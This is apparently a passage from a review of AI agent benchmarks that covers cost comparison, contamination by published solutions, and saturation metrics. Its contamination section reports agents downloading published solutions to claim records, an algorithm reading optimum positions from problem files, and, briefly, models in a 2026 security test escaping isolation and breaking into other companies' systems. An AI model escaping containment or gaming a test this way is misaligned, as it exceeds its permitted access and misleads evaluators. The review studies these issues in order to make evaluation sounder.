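Much of AgenticEvolve's high cost with GLM is due to cache prices. Repeated input made up about 87% of its bill, so at DeepSeek's cache price the $4.48 run would have cost roughly $1 for the same search and results.

An equal token budget is the fairer basis for comparing search methods that use the same model, because price changes can't affect the result. But a simple total counts cached and newly generated tokens equally, even though a generated token can cost 200 times as much as a cached one at DeepSeek's prices. The sixfold gap between proposals and samples in the October study may be smaller when measured in money, because much of the extra text is cheaper input.

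When agents use different models, an equal spending limit is fairer than an equal token limit, because a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. However, the result holds only for the prices on the day of the test. Researchers can publish the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens for each model so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

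Time limits are harder to convert because they depend on the hardware, the provider's speed and the number of attempts running at once. The computer can also affect the score. Four of the 90 final programs in Peng and colleagues' heuristic experiments tuned their settings until a time limit ran out, so they could do worse on a busy machine. Gideoni and colleagues ran ALE-Bench on their own computers with adjusted time limits, and warn that their scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from other setups.

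## Contamination by published solutions

A model that has been exposed to a benchmark's solutions can score well without being good at the task. This problem, called contamination, is a risk for most of the suites described so far because they draw on contests, research papers and software projects whose solutions are public.

A solution can reach a model in three ways. The training data may contain it, an agent with web access may look it up during the run, or the benchmark itself may reveal it. A benchmark can reveal a solution in a data file the agent can open or in a prompt that describes the winning method, as some circle-packing prompts partly do. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, note that coding tasks can also reveal their solutions when a project's version history includes the change the agent is supposed to make.

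Angulo and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of contamination through training. A model may have seen the task itself, its source material, a later report of the answer, or many other tasks built on the same pattern. Keeping the test private prevents only the first. For example, the *FrontierOR* team wrote a new description of every problem, but a model may have read the research papers behind the problems, which date from 1992 to 2025.

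### What a copied solution earns

In these suites, the score for copying a published solution depends on the scoring rule, whereas a copied answer gets full marks on a test with an answer key.

| Suite | Likely result of copying the best published solution |
|---|---|
| MathConstruct | A pass |
| GSO | Usually a pass, because the copy is as fast as the developer's version |
| Endless Exam | A score of 1, or slightly more if the reference is out of date |
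| HorizonMath, record problems | A fail, because the model has to beat the record |
| FrontierCS 2 | A fail wherever the task demands more speed than the authors' code has |
| ALE-Bench | First place in the contest, or close to it |

Copying a record therefore can't raise a score above an up-to-date reference, so a model that scores higher must have added something. A high rank in an old contest doesn't guarantee that the model added anything. Organisers and contestants publish their methods after a contest, and Imajuku and colleagues note that people often beat its best score once it is over. A model could copy one of these later programs and outrank everyone in the original standings without contributing a new idea.

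### Testing for solutions in the training data

If models had memorised contest solutions, they should do better on contests held before their training data ended than on later ones. Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance on ALE-Bench against contest date and saw no notable change around the training cutoff.

The plot could easily miss a moderate effect, because each model's performance varies greatly between problems. The newest contest in the suite also ended in April 2025, so a model with training data up to January 2025 had only about three months of contests that it couldn't have seen. The check can't be repeated for newer models, since any model with training data from after April 2025 could have seen all 40 problems.

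A contest organiser who is also a co-author then read the 12 programs that had reached a performance of 2,000 or more after repeated refinement, and found none similar enough to a human contestant's program to suggest plagiarism. The organiser knew the leading solutions well, so this is fairly good evidence that the models had not copied them outright. It is weaker evidence that they had not borrowed ideas, because good contestants often arrive at the same standard methods independently. Nobody read the lower-scoring programs, which could have contained copied parts.

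For MathConstruct, Balunović and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the problems and compared 12 models' scores on the original and reworded versions. A model that had memorised the original text should do worse on the reworded version. The scores nearly matched, except that o1-mini did 4.0 percentage points better on the original, with a margin of error of 3.6. That difference would be statistically significant if o1-mini were the only model tested, but it is not after a correction for testing 12 models.

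The comparison left out o1 and o3-mini, the two best models in the main evaluation. It also tested only whether models had memorised the wording. A model that had memorised the trick of putting (i − j)² in row i and column j would recognise the matrix problem in either version.

*FrontierOR* tested whether models remembered the methods themselves. Each model saw only the title of a source paper and had to describe the problem and the algorithm. A separate AI judge with access to the full paper flagged any answer containing correct details that a model was unlikely to guess from the title. It flagged answers on 103 of the 180 papers for Claude Fable 5, 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

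Recalling a paper did not seem to help Fable 5 much. Excluding the 103 tasks whose papers it seemed to recall raised its quality–time efficiency (the share of instances on which its program found a good enough solution at least as fast as Gurobi) from 39% to 42%, which implies a score of about 37% on those tasks. The share of good enough solutions, regardless of speed, fell from 60% to 57%.

These comparisons are between different tasks, however, and the well-remembered papers may describe harder problems, which could hide any benefit from memory. In a second analysis, the team removed every task with a flag for any model, which left 74. Fable 5 accounted for 103 of the 106 removed tasks. The judge had flagged only eight papers for Qwen3.8-Max, yet that model's efficiency fell from 21% to 15% on the smaller set. Most of that drop must come from the different mix of tasks, which would make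 a memory effect of a few points hard to detect.

The audit can also miss papers, because a model may fail to recall a method from a title but recognise it from a detailed description of the problem. A model may also recall the method from the title without recognising it from the description, and *FrontierOR* stresses that a flag does not prove the model used what it remembered.

### How much does a known solution help?

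Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this guesswork in *EVODUET* by putting the relevant documents in the prompt. They used OpenEvolve on 31 optimization tasks. For ten simple ones, the document stated a solution outright, such as the coordinates of 13 atoms in their best known arrangement. For the other 21, it described methods, formulas or settings that a strong program had used. A run's score is the share of the gap it closed between the starting program and the reference, and scores are averaged here by type of document.

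| Document | Qwen3.5-9B without it | Qwen3.5-9B with it | GPT-5.6 Luna without it | GPT-5.6 Luna with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a solution (10 tasks) | 69% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Describes methods (21 tasks) | 44% | 47% | 62% | 68% |

Qwen, the small model, gained a great deal from ready-made solutions and little from methods. Even a stated solution did not always help. On one task, the document gave the best sequence of 27 plus and minus signs in compressed notation, but Qwen still averaged only 75%.

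The solutions made no difference for the stronger model, because it could already solve the simple tasks. A contamination test based on score changes will therefore not detect contamination on tasks that a model can solve without help, even if the model is given the solution.

### Looking up the record

The paper's main subject is EvoDuet, a system that adds web search to OpenEvolve. Before writing each new program, the model decides whether to search the web, reuse pages it has already found, or use no web pages. After a search, it predicts what score each page would lead to and keeps the most promising pages. The recorded queries show what the model was looking for.

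In one run on the 26-circle packing problem, GPT-5.6 Luna included a best known sum of radii, 2.635977, in its first web query. The pages it found had no coordinates. The model wrote its own optimizer, which raised the sum from 1.390 to 2.628 in one step and reached 2.635983 by the seventh iteration. It later searched for the record holder's source file, but its final program contains no retrieved coordinates. The same model also reached 2.635983 in OpenEvolve without web access, so the search was unnecessary.

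A lookup made more difference on the Erdős minimum overlap problem. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of n so that the most common difference between a number in the first group and a number in the second occurs as few times as possible, relative to n. For very large n, a solution is a step function that gives the share of numbers in each region that go into the first group.

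| GPT-5.6 Luna's result | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best run without web search, with eight candidates per step | 0.380917 |
| A run that used a sequence from radar engineering as a starting point | 0.380915 |
| A run that downloaded a published solution | 0.380859 |
| The same run's best program without the download | 0.381004 |
| Reference | 0.380868 |

The downloaded solution was better than the reference, so the run beat the reference without discovering anything new. Jeong and colleagues disclose the download but still count the problem among the eight on which they report beating the previous best score. In another of the eight, which asks for a spacecraft trajectory to a comet, the model started from a published trajectory it had found. Its final trajectory requires a total change in velocity of 1.396 km/s, compared with 1.553 km/s for the reference, but the published trajectory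 may already have included some of that improvement.

Direct reuse of published solutions was uncommon. Across 82 runs, GPT-5.6 Luna downloaded a published solution in two and pasted numbers from one into its code in four. In 40 runs, the model seems to have used a published score or construction as a guide while writing its own solver. The count of 40 is approximate because it was produced by automatic rules.

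Searching the web did not help on the two AtCoder problems in the set, although strong solutions to them are public. Average scores were lower with EvoDuet than without it in four of six combinations of model and number of candidates. An agent could reach first place by copying a top program, but these agents either did not find one or could not use it.

### The answer in the problem file

Naeem, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *ARES-LSHADE*, describe a leak in a benchmark's files. They were preparing an entry for a competition in which people use language models to design optimization algorithms. The test set has 24 functions, most with 30 variables. Each function has one or more local minima, and the algorithm has to find the lowest. The rules allow it to learn about a function only by evaluating it at chosen points.

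The files that define the functions also list the lowest point of each valley. An early version of the algorithm read these positions and started a standard local search from each one. It solved all 24 functions in tests with a small budget. Claude had previously redesigned another part of the algorithm about 30 times without access to the positions, and had got stuck at 16 or 17 functions solved.

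The perfect result made the team suspicious, and they removed the component before submitting their entry. The final version succeeded in 510 of 744 runs. It solved 15 functions in every run and failed every run on six others. On one of those six, all 31 runs ended in the same local minimum, exactly 5.0 above the global minimum. A search that starts from the listed positions avoids this local minimum without exploring.

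A less extreme result might not have prompted anyone to check. The submitted algorithm still reads three facts about each function's shape, such as whether the function is rotated. The previous year's winner did the same, but Naeem and colleagues concede that a strict judge might object. They propose that every entry declare which data fields its algorithm reads.

### Defences

Changing a problem's parameters makes a stored answer useless, which is one reason MathConstruct has several variations of each problem. However, a model that knows the general construction can still solve the variations. In ALE-Bench, changing the input doesn't protect against copied programs, because a winning program works on any input. Changing parameters is also difficult for record problems, because each new set needs its own reference result.

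Rewording a task's statement takes little effort, but it only makes the problem harder to recognize without changing it, and new wording can change scores for reasons unrelated to contamination. When *FrontierOR* replaced Claude-written descriptions of 20 tasks with ones by OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.6's efficiency fell by five points while its solution quality rose by two.

A benchmark could let agents search the web but block certain terms, such as the problem's name or the record value. That would have stopped GPT-5.6 Luna's first circle-packing query. But an agent can describe a problem without naming it, or search in another language. Jeong and colleagues found Japanese phrases in 134 of about 32,000 queries, all of them on the two AtCoder problems. An English blocklist could miss such queries, and a long list would also block useful pages about methods.

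Turning off internet access is much more reliable, but solutions can still be in the training data or in files inside the test environment. It can also fail against a very capable agent. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test with deliberately relaxed safety settings escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. Accounts differ on whether they obtained an answer key. Angulo and colleagues do not consider telling a system to avoid looking for answers a defence, because it depends on the system obeying.

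Private tasks keep the exact questions out of training data. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private tasks also make results harder for outsiders to verify. Hiding the reference offers narrower protection, since it withholds a target score but the record may still be in the literature. FrontierCS 2 has a similar limit, because the code it hides from the agent came from a published paper.

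Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing each question only as the internal numbers a model computes when it reads it, which models can answer from but not train on. This would do little for record problems, where contamination comes from published solutions rather than from the questions.

New contests are the best defence against contamination for tasks that ask for heuristic programs, because nobody has published a solution when the contest begins. But AtCoder had held only 49 rated heuristic contests by May 2025, and each stops being new once people publish their solutions. Scores from different contests are also hard to compare, because the problems differ. Open problems give similar protection for tasks that ask for mathematical objects, since a model can match the record by copying a published solution but can't beat it that way.

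### Cheating or research

Angulo and colleagues treat prior access as contamination only when a system reaches its score by some route other than the ability the score is supposed to show. Mathematicians read the literature before they attack a problem, and a company that needs a delivery planner should let its engineers use published methods. Downloading the Erdős solution is likewise a sensible way to get a good solution, but it is not evidence that the model can find one.

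Some lookups are plainly research. In one task, the aim is to run quantum circuits on a chip with as few swaps (operations that exchange the contents of two qubits) as possible. GPT-5.6 Luna found a paper on a related problem whose method gives less weight to later steps, and used this idea in its own program. The program needed 14,835 swaps on one set of circuits, compared with 15,186 for the reference. Reading the valley positions from a problem file is different, because a real optimization problem doesn't come with a list of places where the optimum might be.

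A benchmark that allows web lookups can measure how much they help by testing each agent with and without web access, keeping everything else the same, and publishing both scores. The Endless Exam compares models without tools to models with both code and web access, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much came from lookups. Adding a third condition, with code but no web access, would separate the two effects.

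The benchmark should also record what happened in each run. Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's authors cannot certify in advance that an agent won't find the answers, so whoever runs the test has to check the log and publish the finding with the score. Their proposed form accepts "unknown", which is often the only honest answer about training data. For an optimization task, the tester could also use the log to report the best score the agent reached without a published solution. In the Erdős run, that score was 0.381004, which would appear next to 0.380859.

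## What happens when a benchmark stops telling agents apart

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the systems it should compare. This can happen even with open-ended scores, which can rise above the best known solution. For example, several code-search frameworks reached the same sum of radii on the 26-circle packing problem. Agents can tie because they have reached the optimum or a practical limit, because they have passed every human contestant, because the pass mark is too low, or because their scores differ by less than the noise. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to test for each one.

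### Testing for each cause

Mathematicians have proved that the largest cap set in six dimensions has 112 points. No agent can beat that score, so this instance cannot distinguish between agents that reach it. More generally, if the best score on an instance equals a proven bound, or a hardware limit for GPU kernels, no agent can improve on it. A large gap between the score and the bound is only weak evidence that improvement is possible, because the bound itself may be unattainable.

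The benchmark's own rules can also limit results. The Endless Exam's answer formats do this for trifference codes of length 64, so later agents can tie Claude Opus 5.5's code but not beat it.

ALE-Bench ranks agents against human contestants, so agents that beat every human tie. OpenAI's easy win at the 2026 AtCoder finals suggests that such ties will become common. When several agents tie for first on a problem, one can compare their raw scores. If the scores differ, the problem can still separate the agents, and only the ranking against humans cannot.

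Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored ALE-Bench runs from 145 models to test the effect of pass marks. They sorted the top ten models into tiers, starting a new tier whenever the next model in the ranking was significantly worse than the best model in the current tier. Ranked by average performance, the ten formed three tiers, although 40 problems are too few to be sure of more than two. When a run only had to match the median human contestant to pass, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier. If a graded score separates agents that tie under a pass mark, as it did here, the pass mark is too low.

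Agents that pass the same task can still differ widely in performance. Terminal-Bench is a pass/fail suite of command-line tasks. Some of them measure a quantity such as running time, but only to check it against a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks and recorded the quantities. On a portfolio-optimization task, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9, while the other two matched the reference solution's 1.3.

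A poor averaging rule can hide differences between agents, just as a low pass mark can. The official SWE-fficiency score, a harmonic mean in which failed tasks dominate, put all seven models in the re-scoring study into one tier. Counting how often each model matched the speed of the developers' code separated them into four tiers.

Agents should be compared task by task to judge whether a gap between their average scores is noise. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with eight runs per task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 44.2%. Their 95% intervals overlap, but much of the uncertainty in each average arises because some tasks are harder for every model. When the two are compared on the same tasks, the interval for Fable's lead is 3.7 to 17.1 points, so the lead is probably real. Astra's lead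 over Claude Opus 5.5 is only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance if it is about as uncertain as Fable's lead. More runs would hardly help, because scores vary far more between tasks than between runs.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty of that gap:

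R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n),

S = exp(−R²).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores as fractions, and n is the number of test questions. S is close to 1 when the leading models' scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are clearly different. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 85%. Then R is 0.48 and S is 0.79, which counts as high saturation because it falls between the thresholds for "high" (0.7) and "very high" (0.9).

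Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high in 14 of those. Age and test-set size were most consistently linked to saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Benchmarks made by experts also seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

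Whether models chose from given answers or wrote their own made no clear difference. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference either, but only four of the benchmarks did this, so it is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

The link with test-set size is partly built into the index, because the same gap counts for more when n is larger. The count of 29 also depends on the use of √n, which Akhtar and colleagues chose so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. With plain n, as in the usual standard error, S in the example above would fall from 0.79 to 0.01. When they made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

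When the leading models are tied, a benchmark is defined as saturated if they are near its ceiling and as "stagnated" if they are not. The index can't be used to distinguish the two cases because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling.

The formula also needs adapting for open-ended scores, because s(1 − s) is negative at a relative quality of, for example, 1.4. Dong and colleagues instead used the spread of the task-by-task differences between two models. On the same ALE-Bench runs, this version gave 0.07 for average performance and 1.00 for the pass mark set at the median human.

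### Larger instances

When agents reach the optimum on an instance, a benchmark can use a larger instance with the same rules. Zhang studied this with size–quality curves, which plot relative quality against problem size. Four models each gave two answers per size, and invalid answers counted as zero. The table shows the averages for graphs in which no vertex has more than three neighbours. The diameter is the largest number of edges allowed on the shortest path between any two vertices.

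| Diameter | Vertices in reference graph | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 132 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 360 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Astra almost matched the reference at diameter 6, but all four models fell far below it at diameter 10. The larger graphs left much more room for improvement but did not separate the models better. Astra's lead over the next model shrank from 0.75 to 0.13. An instance that is too hard can push every score towards zero, which makes the models as hard to compare as when they all score near the top.

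The curves are also noisy because there are so few answers per size. On graphs with up to four neighbours per vertex, Astra gave one answer per size. Its score rose from 0.53 at diameter 5 to 0.98 at diameter 6, then fell to 0.15 at diameter 7. A graph that is valid for diameter 6 is also valid for diameter 7, so submitting the diameter-6 graph again would have scored about 0.55. The score of 0.15 reflects one bad answer more than the difficulty of the larger problem.

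A larger instance isn't always harder, either. Joining every point of one six-dimensional cap set to every point of another gives a valid cap set in twelve dimensions. Both of Astra's answers in twelve dimensions used this method with two sets of 112 points, which gives 112² = 12,544 points. That is 97% of the best known size, 12,928, whereas Astra averaged 88% in ten dimensions. It is also 24.8% of the proven upper bound of 50,571, but nobody knows how much of that gap can be closed.

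### Gap closed

For agents that have passed the reference, Zhang also measures progress towards the proven bound. When larger values are better, the gap closed is

max(0, ln(a/h) / ln(b/h)),

where a is the submission's objective value, h is the reference and b is the bound. If the reference is 100 and the bound 400, a construction of size 200 closes half the gap, because two doublings lead from 100 to 400 and it has achieved one.

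On the 64 instances with proven bounds, Luna with tools closed an average of 4.7% of the gap, Astra 6.3% and Opus 5.5 7.5%. Using logarithms limits the effect of outliers. For example, Opus 5.5's trifference code has a relative quality of 27 but closes about 20% of its gap.

The gap-closed score can't distinguish between agents that are below the reference, because they all score zero. No model beat any of the 30 published records, so the averages come entirely from instances with generated references.

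The 7.5% also doesn't mean that 92.5% of the possible progress remains, because a task's bound may be impossible to reach. In one task, the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a 138×138 grid without including any three that form a corner (a point and two others the same distance from it, one horizontally and one vertically). The bound is 19,044, the total number of points in the grid, but no valid answer can include them all.

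### Computing power or ideas

One objection to larger instances is that they may reward computing power rather than better ideas. Zhang tested how much extra search helps by running the exam's reference programs for 600 seconds instead of 10. In the eight families Zhang classes as search-resistant, the generated baseline improved by less than 10% on every instance tested.

For cap sets in ten dimensions, the longer search raised the result from 1,140 to 1,202 points, still far below the 2,240 that a standard product construction gives. It did not improve the results on the Schur tasks with six, seven and eight colours. The main exception was the Heilbronn problems, where results roughly doubled. A larger Heilbronn instance could therefore mostly test computing power, which is probably not true of a larger Schur instance.

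The experiment shows only that these particular programs gain little from more time. An agent can also use computing power to invent and test new methods. On OWE-Bench, all six models that Cole and colleagues tested at different time limits did better with more time, and their ranking changed. OpenAI's models did best under short limits, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best at the full limit of 4 to 18 hours per task.

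Larger instances can also fail because their answers are too long to write out. The exam's longest reference answer takes 77,528 of the 128,000 tokens that a model without tools may use. Much larger objects would need compact descriptions, which don't exist for every kind of construction.

### New tasks

New tasks can help whatever caused the tie, but experts have to write and check them. FrontierCS had 156 problems when it came out in December 2025, and a later description, *Frontier-CS*, lists 238. Reviewers for OWE-Bench accepted only 26 of the roughly 400 proposed tasks that passed automated checks.

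To select hard tasks, Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent got two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling. They acknowledge that this lowers the scores and can put the models used for the selection at a disadvantage. They used four models from two companies to reduce that bias.

When a benchmark's tasks change, its new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that AI companies published with their leading models. Only about a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same company's previous model.

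Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue against automatically replacing a saturated benchmark. They studied CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Leading agents had almost the same accuracy but differed in cost and in consistency between runs. High scores also made the benchmark's faults easier to find, because weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into them. The team found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts. When every agent reaches the optimum on a construction task, the cost of reaching it is an obvious second measure.

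### Stronger references and scores that depend on other agents

Raising a pass mark can separate today's best agents but makes weaker ones look alike. When Dong and colleagues set ALE-Bench's pass mark at the winner's score, the top ten of the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem.

They recommend a graded score instead:

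log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base), limited to the range from 0 to 3,

where J is the program's raw score, J_base is that of a contestant at the bottom quartile and J_ref is the median contestant's. If these contestants scored 1,000 and 2,000 points, a program with 4,000 points gets 2, and one with 8,000 or more gets 3. This score separated the top ten into two tiers among the older models and three among the newer ones. It too will saturate if many programs reach 3, and the benchmark will then need a stronger reference.

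A stronger reference also makes old scores harder to use. Uncapped ratios are easy to convert, but most FrontierCS scores are capped at 100 once a program matches the expert's solution. If that solution improves, someone has to check the raw results to see which old 100s would still be 100.

In one FrontierCS problem, agents pack a given number of unit squares into as small a square as possible. Matching the human record earns 95 points, and the last five are for beating it. However, the formula Mang and colleagues give also awards 95 to any packing that gets at least 91% of the way from the simple grid to the record, so agents in that range tie even if one finds a tighter packing than another.

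Scoring agents against one another requires no reference and has no fixed ceiling, but each agent's score depends on which other agents are included. When Dong and colleagues scored ALE-Bench models by percentile, adding or removing other models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs. Percentiles also don't show progress that all agents share, so they would stay the same if every agent became twice as good.

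Scores from the old and new versions of a benchmark can stay partly comparable if a few old agents are run on the new version. Dong and colleagues tested this by dividing ALE-Bench into an "old" half and a harder "new" half. Rerunning three agents linked the two scales almost as accurately as rerunning all the old agents. This requires far fewer runs, but it is possible only while those three agents are still available.
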